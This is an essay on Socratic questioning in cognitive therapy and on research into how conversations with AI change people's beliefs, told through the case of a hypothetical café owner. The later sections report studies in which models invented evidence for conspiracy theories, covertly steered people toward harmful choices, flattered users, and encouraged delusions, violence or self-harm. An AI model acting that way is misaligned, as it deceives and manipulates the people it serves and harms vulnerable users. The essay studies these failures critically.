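Cognitive therapists disagree about whether they should have an answer in mind when they question a patient's belief. Beck and Weishaar (1989), in a passage quoted by the Center for Deployment Psychology, wrote that patients decide for themselves whether to "reject, modify, or maintain" a belief, and that the therapist never means to "exhort or cajole" them. But Mollick (2021), in *Socratic Dialogue in Action-Packed CBT*, a report on one of Padesky's talks, describes Beck's questions as gently leading patients to change their thinking, and contrasts them with Padesky's. In Kazantzis, Fairburn and colleagues' *Unresolved issues regarding the research and practice of cognitive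 behavior therapy*, a panel of experts that included Padesky discussed whether the questions are meant to inform, correct or dispute.

Some treatments question a belief with the answer already decided. In cognitive processing therapy (CPT), a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the therapist looks for "stuck points", beliefs about the trauma that keep the patient from recovering. The trial protocol *Using the multiphase optimization strategy to adapt cognitive processing therapy (CPT MOST)* describes the therapist's stance as respectful curiosity, but the aim is for veterans to realise that these beliefs are inaccurate.

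A University of Washington training sheet has a similar example, apparently about a client who feels guilty for not stopping a violent man. The therapist asks who was bigger and what the man could have done to the client or their mother, and concludes that the client had "some really good reasons" not to make him angrier. These questions are leading, but they are hard to object to because the client is suffering from a mistaken belief and the therapist has excellent grounds for thinking it mistaken. An assistant has no such grounds for telling Dana that a café with growing trade will fail.

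Even Padesky's own experiments can be less open than they sound. She suggests that a depressed client who feels too tired to do anything rate their energy, walk across the room to look at a poster, and rate it again. If their energy rises, they learn that activity can help, and if it stays the same, they learn that they can be active while tired. Only a fall in energy leaves much chance that the client was right, and even then one explanation she offers is that they were ruminating.

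Leading questions also have a drawback that plain statements don't. Padesky wants clients to feel that their discoveries are their own, and even to copy them out by hand, which is a good idea if the client made the discovery. But if a questioner planted the conclusion, Dana will defend it as her own and won't think to ask where it came from. She may also like the person who planted it. Padesky cites an experiment by Heiniger and co-workers in which people watched a ten-minute video of a therapist who either explained things to a client with panic disorder or used questions to draw them out of the client. The viewers rated the questioning therapist as more helpful and more empathetic. An assistant that already has an opinion about the café should therefore state it, so that Dana can argue with it.

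### Does the questioning work?

Nobody had studied Socratic questioning in CBT when Padesky gave her 1993 talk, and there is still little research. Some of the best evidence comes from a 2015 Ohio State University study, in which Braun and co-workers found that therapists' use of Socratic questioning in early sessions predicted how much clients' depression improved from one session to the next. PsyPost's *Socratic questioning one technique therapists use that really helps depressed patients* reports that this held even after accounting for the relationship between therapist and client.

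*Cognitive Bias and Medication Use Moderate the Relation of Socratic Questioning* (Vittorio, Braun and colleagues, 2021) then examined which clients benefit most. Trained observers rated the questioning in the first three sessions of 55 adults with major depression. Questioning predicted improvement more strongly among clients who were too pessimistic about their future and among those not taking antidepressants, though both differences were small. *Using Socratic Questioning to promote cognitive change and achieve depressive symptom reduction* (Vittorio, Murphy and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, reports evidence that questioning helps by changing how clients think.

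The 2021 study compared each client's sessions with one another, so lasting differences between clients can't explain the result. But the therapists did not choose at random when to ask more questions. A client who is already starting to recover may be easier to question, and would probably have felt better the following week anyway. We also don't know whether the benefit lasts. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), a review of the research, found no studies of how patients were doing at the end of therapy.

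A bigger problem with applying these studies to Dana is that they are about depression. Depressed clients often believe something worse than the facts support, and most would be relieved to find out that they were wrong. Dana wants her belief to be true, so a question about the evidence could lead to bad news for her. We can therefore learn little from success with depressed clients about how to question someone whose hopes are too high.

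### Consent, values and true complaints

A person who starts therapy for panic attacks may not expect to change her mind about her marriage. Her therapist can't list in advance every belief that might change, but can explain the method and ask her to agree to it. CPT therapists explain the reasons for the treatment in the first session. Many cognitive therapists also teach clients to question their own thoughts. *Mind Over Mood*, a workbook by Dennis Greenberger and Padesky, has 60 worksheets for this.

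This openness is cognitive therapy's best reply to the charge of manipulation. A guilt trip or a false deadline usually loses its force once the target understands it. A client who understands Socratic questioning can still benefit from it, and she can use it to test the therapist's claims. But a client who agrees to the method hasn't agreed to discuss everything. If Dana agrees to go through the café's figures, she hasn't invited questions about whether she is a good mother. The assistant should ask again before moving to another belief.

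Therapists can also pass on their own values without noticing. Padesky's manual describes a client who said that his life lacked meaning and then talked for ten minutes without mentioning his wife or children. When the therapist asked how they fitted in, he began to cry, and it emerged that he felt cut off from them. The question helped him, but it also implied that a man ought to find meaning in his family. The manual allows for this with a hypothetical client who replies that he wants a purpose beyond his family, but many people in therapy aren't confident enough to correct their therapist.

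Defining success also involves values. Beck and Weishaar have patients weigh the emotional and behavioural consequences of a belief, and Padesky's manual suggests considering which questions are most likely to promote hope and confidence. But a false belief can have pleasant consequences. Dana's faith in the café may be what gets her out of bed, and a helper who chose questions to promote hope would not question it, nor would a sycophantic model.

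Another criticism is that calling a thought "distorted" can dismiss a true complaint. Suppose a woman correctly thinks that her manager passes her over because of her sex. A therapist who treats this as a negative automatic thought will ask her for other explanations, and there are always some. She probably has no proof, since managers rarely write such reasons down. She could leave therapy feeling better but less sure that her manager is discriminating against her.

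Cognitive therapists can reply that the method has a column for evidence in favour of the thought, that the patient may keep the thought, and that a therapist who finds unexpected facts should change the plan. If the manager is discriminating, therapist and patient should discuss what to do about him. The 2023 review argues that Socratic questions can make therapists more sensitive to diversity. This is a good reply if the therapist treats the belief as an open question, but calling it "distorted" makes that harder because it presumes that the belief is wrong. An assistant that has read only a few messages will sometimes be wrong about which beliefs are biased, so it has even more reason to avoid the word.

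### When AI questions a negative thought

In *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written text as a way to question beliefs. They used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to draft replies to four everyday setbacks, such as a friend taking a long time to answer a message, and then edited the drafts. Each of 389 adults, mostly students, imagined one setback and read one reply. Before and after reading it, they rated how believable they found a negative thought, such as that the friend was rejecting them. They also wrote a more balanced thought of their own, which two coders scored.

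| Reply | Fall in belief (1–7 scale) | Felt pushy or preachy (1–7) | Quality of own balanced thought (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 0.29 | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| Empathy only | 0.58 | 2.67 | 1.80 |
| Socratic questions only | 0.77 | 3.41 | 2.02 |
| Empathy, then questions | 1.00 | 2.84 | 2.34 |

Questions changed the belief more than empathy did, but people found them pushier. Starting with empathy and then asking questions seems to give the benefits of both. But no group read the questions before the empathy, so we can't tell whether the order matters.

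Empathy alone reduced belief about twice as much as neutral information did, although it gave people no evidence about the friend. It may have calmed them enough to think of other explanations, and their balanced thoughts were somewhat better than those of the neutral group. Or they may simply have felt better, which made a gloomy thought less convincing. If so, the risk for Dana is that the same warmth could make a hopeful thought more convincing.

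Liu and colleagues treat every fall in belief as an improvement, but some of the negative thoughts could have been true. In one scenario, a teacher or peer asks for substantial revisions, and the negative thought is that the work is poor, which is sometimes true. A good reply should lower belief in false thoughts but not in true ones, and the experiment couldn't show whether these replies did. Some other researchers train models to turn negative thoughts into positive ones, which Beck and Weishaar expressly said is not cognitive therapy.

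The participants also read one fixed reply and couldn't argue with it, so the experiment didn't test whether a chatbot would keep asking leading questions or give in when the user insisted. The warm models in Ibrahim's study tended to give in, especially to users who were upset. The participants had also consented to take part and knew that AI had drafted the text, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a slow reply may not expect it to examine her thinking. Liu and colleagues note that recent reviews of AI mental health support call for a clearly defined task, privacy protection, crisis procedures and clear accountability.

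### The proposal for a Socratic AI

Koralus (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The philosophic turn for AI agents* that AI should use something like Socratic dialogue to help with decisions of every kind. Koralus starts from a dilemma. Modern life demands more decisions than people can handle, so without help they lose agency, the ability to act effectively. But if an AI arranges their choices, they lose autonomy, because their judgments are no longer their own.

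Koralus's main target is the nudge, a change in how choices appear that steers people without removing any option, such as enrolling staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. He accepts some nudges but thinks AI would make them dangerous. If each person gets a different nudge, people can't compare their experiences and object. And if AI filters most decisions through somebody's idea of what is good for people, they get less practice at noticing when that idea is wrong.

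Questions can also change a person's mind by prompting them to use their own judgment. Suppose your watch has stopped at twelve, and you happen to look at it at noon. Do you know what time it is? Most people say you don't, even though your belief is true and you have a good reason for it. Many students who are asked this question give up the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone else supplied the question, but the students reached that conclusion themselves.

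Koralus concedes that people can also use questions to manipulate, so he needs a test for good ones. He says that a judgment is in "erotetic equilibrium" (*erotetic* means to do with questions) if it would survive an appropriate range of further questions. In his view, an outside influence preserves a person's autonomy if it is meant to help them reach such judgments. His counterexample is a food delivery app that asks a hurried customer whether they have seen what is most popular today. Afraid of missing out, the customer orders something they would not have chosen after some thought.

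The friend who asked only about Dana's doubts clearly fails this test, though several accounts of manipulation give no clear answer about that case. If those questions persuade Dana to close the café, she might change her mind when someone asks about the mornings, so the friend has made her judgment less stable.

It is harder to say which questions belong in the appropriate range. Koralus leaves this to communities of truth-seekers, and lets users choose which communities their AI should draw on. Dana could choose a forum of café owners who pride themselves on never giving up, and none of their questions would shake her optimism. Koralus also wants AI systems to compete in a market on qualities that include ease of use and fit with the user's personality, which could easily favour systems that ask comfortable questions.

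A belief can remain stable through a long series of questions and still be false, because someone who is good at rationalising has an answer to everything. Koralus requires the AI to seek the truth as well, but then its own view will influence what it asks. He accepts this and compares the AI to a philosophy tutor, whose students often can't tell what the tutor thinks. That works in a tutorial, where students expect the tutor to probe their views, but Dana expects an answer about her café.

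The proposal is purely conceptual, and Koralus reports no trial with users. He does recognise that asking questions without end leads to paralysis. Dana loses about $100 for every day she spends thinking. If she hasn't worked out after a few questions that she needs 30 more customers a day, the assistant should do the sum for her and show its working.

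## What conversations with AI do to beliefs people want to keep

Doing the sum for Dana helps only if figures can change the mind of someone who hopes they are wrong. Researchers have tested something similar by having language models argue with people about conspiracy theories, politics and money. Others have studied the effects of a model taking the user's side. Most participants had less at stake than Dana does, but the experiments give some idea of how an assistant's answer might affect her belief.

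### Arguing with people who believe in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy beliefs should be hard to change through conversation. Someone who thinks NASA faked the moon landings can dismiss every official denial as part of the plot, and psychologists have often attributed such beliefs to motivated reasoning or group loyalty.

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it, then rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory by responding to their evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change was still there two months later. These effects were large (*d* = 0.79 and 1.15), whereas corrections of misinformation usually have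 modest effects that are smaller among committed believers.

The facts were only one possible cause. The researchers had told participants that the AI was neutral, so people may have deferred to a machine that seemed impartial. They may also have liked the polite attention, or given up because the replies were so long. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the same team removed these features one at a time, with 2,193 new participants.

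| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First (GPT-4) | Original dialogue | 10.9 |
| First | Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| First | Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Model instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Model instructed to be brief | 13.8 |
| First | Model instructed to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
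| Second (GPT-5.2) | Original dialogue | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Second | Dialogue about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Only taking away the facts and arguments made a clear difference. Without them, the model still said the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. It built about as much rapport as the original model. The model that only informed people built much less rapport but changed their beliefs as much as the original did. When asked what had persuaded them, most people whose belief had fallen mentioned facts and logic.

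This suggests that the figures would matter more to Dana than the kind words before them. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so rapport might still help a little. It might also help more with Dana than with someone discussing the moon landings, who has no reason to feel ashamed. Empathy did make a difference in Liu's study of participants' negative thoughts about themselves.

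Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. The single message in the second experiment had about 79% of the full effect. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that neither tailoring political messages nor discussing them with people made them much more persuasive than one generic message. But in the much larger study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message.

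### Whether it matters that the speaker is an AI

Boissin and co-workers repeated the conspiracy conversations with people who believed they were talking to a human expert, and belief in the conspiracies fell by a similar amount. People who trust AI change their beliefs more, but Costello, Pennycook and Rand pooled three experiments and found that even people with fairly low trust in AI changed their beliefs by about 11 points more than the control group.

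Other studies suggest people do treat an AI differently. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Every participant talked to a language model, but some believed it was another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI has no real opinions to change, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people in related experiments were more open to the other side when they thought an AI had written the message.

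Who is speaking may matter less when there are strong facts to discuss than when there are only preferences. That would explain the different results, though nobody has tested it directly. Even on policy questions, a label can make no difference. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, whether they were labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

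A specific reason for distrust has more effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. When participants first read a short warning that the model was biased against their political party, the conversation corrected their belief 28% less, and they pushed back more. So if Dana suspects that an assistant is biased toward her landlord, she may reject a sum she could easily check.

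### The same method with false claims

If people are persuaded mainly by facts, we might hope that a model could talk them out of false beliefs more easily than into them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it.

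Their first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Among 1,092 participants, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions with another 814 people, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o offered invented evidence. It dropped to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. On average, these corrections left people believing the theory less than they had before the first conversation.

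People rated the misleading model as more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. One reason may be that they had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so the model that argued against their theory also called their judgment into question. An evaluation based only on users' trust would have favored the model that lied to them.

Debunking did have some advantage over promotion. Arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the model argued for it. In a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories.

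The remaining 4.6 points matter because about nine in ten of the theories were false. After the instruction, 5.9% of the model's claims were still wrong, down from 22.8%, and these errors may explain part of the rise. But a model can also mislead people by choosing which facts to tell them, as Dana's friend would if he left out the growth in morning sales.

### How the number of claims affects persuasion

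*The Levers of Political Persuasion* tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 people about 707 political issues. The most persuasive strategy was instructing a model to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. After a month, 36% to 42% of the immediate change in people's views remained.

Lin and co-workers found a similar pattern in real election campaigns. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots that could not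 use facts were much less persuasive. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that people with strong party loyalties moved too.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, argued for British policies they had helped choose and spent about eight hours researching. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In another, professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence.

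The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Many of the human persuaders said they had relied on stories, shared values, or the counselling techniques of open questions and reflective listening, but their conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts.

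Claims do not have to be true to have this effect. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 kinds of persuader and found that the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), which shows that people were poor at noticing false claims. Because these findings are correlations, they don't prove that adding false claims would make a conversation more persuasive.

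This complicates the idea of rational persuasion, which depends on people being able to inspect the evidence. A model that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes is offering evidence, but hardly anyone could inspect it all. If an assistant gives Dana thirty facts about the café trade, it may persuade her more than it would by showing her that she needs 30 more customers a day, even though she could check the second argument herself with simple arithmetic.

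Much of the effect also wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effects of the conspiracy conversations seem to have lasted better, at least over two months, possibly because people keep hearing new arguments about public policy, while few hear more about the particular claims behind their conspiracy theory.

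### Open and hidden influence

People in these experiments usually knew they were discussing a disputed question. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion instead. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

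The experiment shows how much persuasion depends on getting people to have the conversation. The covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often, so the result doesn't show that people are good at resisting hidden influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the large effects in studies have not carried over to the real world. But Dana brought up the café herself and wants to talk about it, so she lacks the protection that most people in the eight-week experiment had.

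People who ask for help with a decision seem to be much more vulnerable. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems about money or emotions. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For the emotional problems, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. In the emotional problems, 12.8% of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with a neutral agent, compared with 42.3% when the agent was secretly promoting one.

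The financial decisions shifted even more often, in about 60% of cases when the agent had a hidden aim. For the neutral agent, the paper reports 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results, both well below 60%. In the emotional problems, 86.4% of people found the agent with the hidden aim helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral agent, and only 8.1% mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive.

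Another group talked to an agent that had a hidden aim and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. This agent led people to harmful options no more often than the agent that had only the hidden aim. Checking for known tactics would therefore miss much of the danger. But the study was small, and participants may have been less careful than usual because they had no money or relationships of their own at risk.

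In the conspiracy experiments, knowing that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference to how much people changed their beliefs. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found the same when the AI had a financial motive. They asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that recommended the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that recommended the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as belonging to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest.

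More active warnings may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson gives people some protection. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about bias also worked, but it protected a misconception. A warning that makes people trust a model less can lead them to resist good advice as well as bad.

An honest assistant therefore loses little by telling Dana what it thinks and why. But a lender's chatbot may also lose little by being open, so disclosure alone won't protect her much from it.

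### When the model agrees

Dana asked the assistant to agree with her, and models often agree with their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments, with 1,604 participants in all, on how this affects people who have quarrelled with someone. In one, the quarrel and the chat were hypothetical. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a live model. Some got a sycophantic model that took their side, and others got one that did not.

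People who got the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right. They were also less willing to repair the relationship than people who got the other model, by 28% in the hypothetical chat and 10% in the live one. Yet they trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. These preferences help explain how training on users' ratings can produce sycophancy.

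The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and included less about how things might look to them. Much of the fault lay in what the replies left out, as with the friend who asked only about Dana's doubts. The experiments compared only two models, so we can't tell from them how using either would compare with not asking an AI. The sycophantic model may have made people more stubborn, or the other model may have made them more forgiving.

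AI doesn't always strengthen a belief by arguing for it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed a model to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Arguing against the views made people less confident in them for up to 21 days, but arguing for them had no detectable effect. People may already have heard the arguments for their own side, or their confidence may have been too high to rise much.

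The people in the experiments on false claims were different. The researchers had chosen them because they were unsure, and a model that argued for the theory changed their beliefs a lot. If uncertainty explains the difference, agreement could affect Dana more than it affects a committed partisan. She seems unsure, since she lies awake over the rent, and people who are sure of something don't usually ask a chatbot to confirm it.

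None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what months of agreement might do. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Some of these people came to believe that they had discovered faster-than-light travel, or that the chatbot was conscious. The researchers described 28 kinds of behaviour and had a Gemini model label every message.

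More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one kind of sycophancy. In over a third, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had great significance, for instance that an idea was likely to become "multibillion-dollar IP". Sometimes it explained away evidence against what the user believed. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after messages in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages.

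The 70% figure is hard to interpret because the researchers counted reflective summaries, in which the chatbot restates what the user has said, as a form of sycophancy. These made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. Counsellors use the same technique, and it is hard to tell from one message whether a summary is helping someone think or only encouraging them. The automatic labels agreed with the researchers' judgments only 78% of the time.

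The worst failures are easier to judge. Researchers read every message the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The chatbots encouraged violence after 33.3% of the violent messages and discouraged it after only 16.7%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of the suicidal messages.

The study can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions. Users and family members shared the logs because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so there was no comparison group. Some participants might have developed similar beliefs anyway. Jared Moore, who led the work, told Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, only that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in," these spirals. But the logs show how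 little resistance a person can meet over thousands of messages, whereas a friend who heard about a faster-than-light engine every day would probably object at some point, or at least stop answering.

### Whether evidence is enough

Costello, Pennycook and Rand conclude that many believers in conspiracy theories respond to evidence much more than the usual picture of motivated reasoning suggests. Their results count against the idea that such people can't be persuaded. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the belief scale ended below it after the full dialogue, compared with 1.5% in the control group. Belief also fell among people whose friends and family shared the theory.

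But most people still thought their theory was more likely true than false. The experiments rule out a strong version of motivated reasoning, in which evidence makes no difference, but they are compatible with Kunda's version. She argues that motivated reasoners need a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, so a model that answers each of their reasons in turn weakens the case they depend on.

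They also provide little evidence about how strongly people wanted their theories to be true. The closest measure was how important the theory was to a person's worldview. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 9.8 points among people who called their theory very important and by 14.7 among the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. Most people lose very little by giving up a theory about the moon landings, whereas Dana would have to accept that she may lose $60,000.

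Dana's belief is also harder to refute. A model can explain why the flag on the moon seemed to wave, but nobody knows how busy the café will be next spring. She has known about the losses for months, so the only new information for her may be how many more customers she needs.

Even if the sum changes Dana's mind, it may not change what she does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which conversations with AI raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that led the most people to act, and giving more information helped change attitudes but did not help get people to act. Dana could accept every figure and still keep the café open. That might be a failure to face the facts, or she might think another year is worth the money.

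### Whether an assistant can stay out of it

A cautious developer might prefer an assistant that left Dana's belief alone, and some evidence suggests that this is possible. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models clearly changed people's views when instructed to argue for one side, and had no detectable effect when they gave information without such instructions. But Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, cite a study by Potter and colleagues in which likely voters changed their opinions after talking to a model that nobody had told to persuade them.

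The conspiracy experiments show why it is difficult for an assistant to avoid influencing Dana's belief. The people whose beliefs hardly changed were talking about unrelated topics (cats and dogs, firefighters or the medical system), whereas Dana has asked about her café. If the assistant agrees that the café will recover, it may make her surer, as agreement did for people in the quarrel experiments. If it gives her relevant facts without trying to persuade her, it may still change her mind, since the model that only informed people about conspiracy theories changed their beliefs as much as the one that tried to persuade them.

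The assistant could decline to answer. That would add no argument on either side, but Dana might take it as bad news or ask a chatbot that is more likely to agree with her. She would also miss the one calculation that could show her what to look for. If the assistant gives her the calculation, mentions the busier mornings and says plainly what nobody can know yet, it will probably influence her too, but she can check what it says against her own till.

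## Who decides that a user is reasoning badly, and who consents

Any plan to treat motivated reasoners differently from other users needs a way to identify them, and that method will sometimes misidentify people. If an assistant judges that Dana is fooling herself and doesn't tell her, she can't check that judgment the way she can check a sum against her till.

### How often a detector would be wrong

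Suppose a developer builds a detector that scans conversations and flags users who seem to be reasoning towards a conclusion they want. It catches, say, 80% of the users who are doing this and wrongly flags 15% of those who are not. How far we can trust a flag depends on these rates and on how common motivated reasoning is among the users.

| Out of 1,000 users | If 20% are motivated reasoners | If 10% are |
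|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoners flagged | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 |
| Other people flagged | 120 of 800 | 135 of 900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 57% | 37% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but the second has fewer motivated reasoners to find and more other people to flag by mistake. By Bayes' theorem, a flag multiplies the odds that a user is a motivated reasoner by 80/15, or about 5.3, so odds of 1 to 4 become 4 to 3. Even at the higher rate of motivated reasoning, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 15% to about 2% for nine in ten flags to be correct.

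In practice, the developer would struggle to find any of these numbers. To measure the 80%, someone must already know which users are motivated reasoners, and a few typed messages rarely show that.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem. It used Anthropic's Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025 for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, as when the AI confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, only about one in 250 of our illustrative detector's flags would be correct.

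About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software. A flag would therefore be more likely to be correct in a conversation about a marriage than in one about code. Sharma and colleagues also compared the ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level of the human rating. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated a mild case as moderate would still count as agreeing.

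If the assistant confronts everyone it flags, then at the higher rate it will wrongly tell 120 of the 280 people that they are fooling themselves. Some will be insulted, but they can answer back, as Dana could by mentioning her 15 extra customers a day. The assistant can discover its mistake only if it treats such answers as evidence rather than as further signs of denial.

Silently adapting to flagged users is worse for the people the detector gets wrong, even though it looks kinder. People like Dana, with her friend's one-sided questions, can't correct an adjustment they don't know about. The developer wouldn't hear about the mistakes either, because nobody would complain.

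Because the signal is so weak, it makes more sense for the assistant to offer help that does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong. Anyone who asks whether a business will recover could benefit from a break-even calculation and a question about what would change their mind. If the assistant offers these to everyone who asks, it doesn't need to judge who is reasoning badly. A flag could still be a reason to ask Dana whether she'd like to hear the case against the café.

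### What a therapist has and an assistant lacks

Therapists misjudge people too, but they work under conditions that limit the damage. A therapist and client agree on goals. Over several weeks, the therapist learns whether the client is always hopeful or has become so only since money ran short. A supervisor can ask why the therapist is pushing the client so hard, and a professional body can discipline a therapist who exploits a client.

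An assistant talking to Dana usually has none of this. She has asked for confirmation, it has read a few messages, and nobody specifically responsible for her will review the conversation. It may also give no sign when a case is beyond its ability. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) contrasts AI systems with MRI machines. Radiologists learn how scans go wrong and will pause one if the patient stops holding their breath, whereas users of an AI system often can't tell a reliable output from a failure.

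Buijsman and colleagues also point out that mental health professionals have a duty to help patients recover their autonomy. A client may depend on a therapist for a while, but the therapist should be working towards the client managing alone. A chatbot that is always available has no such goal. Some users of Replika, a companion app, said they could no longer go for a walk without it.

An assistant also has things a therapist lacks, most obviously scale. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 would involve severely vulnerable users. A model that is too pessimistic about small businesses could push thousands of owners in the same direction, while a therapist with the same fault misleads a few clients.

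Memory could make up for some of the missing history. If Dana said in March that she would close unless the losses had halved by September, the assistant could remind her. But a lender's chatbot could use the same memory to learn which kind of praise makes her stop asking about interest rates. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalised models but warns that such models could use a person's values and emotional weak points to persuade them. A system might also gradually move users towards wanting whatever is commercially valuable, which the paper calls "preference laundering", and the company could then truthfully say that it was giving them what they wanted.

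Therapists have commercial interests as well, since many earn more if a client books another session. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about doctors, who control access to medicines and strongly affect how patients understand their own health. Medicine has dealt with this power by training doctors in ethics and making patients' autonomy and interests central principles. So the important difference is the institutions around the helper, and developers could build some of these. For instance, they could have outside reviewers read samples of conversations, with the users' permission.

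### Asking beforehand

Prior consent works best when a person expects the problem. Suppose Dana writes, "I get carried away about this café. When I do, argue with me." If the assistant later challenges her forecast, it is doing what she asked. If it wrongly concludes that she is getting carried away, it also does her less harm, because she knows why it is arguing and can tell it that this time she has numbers to support her forecast.

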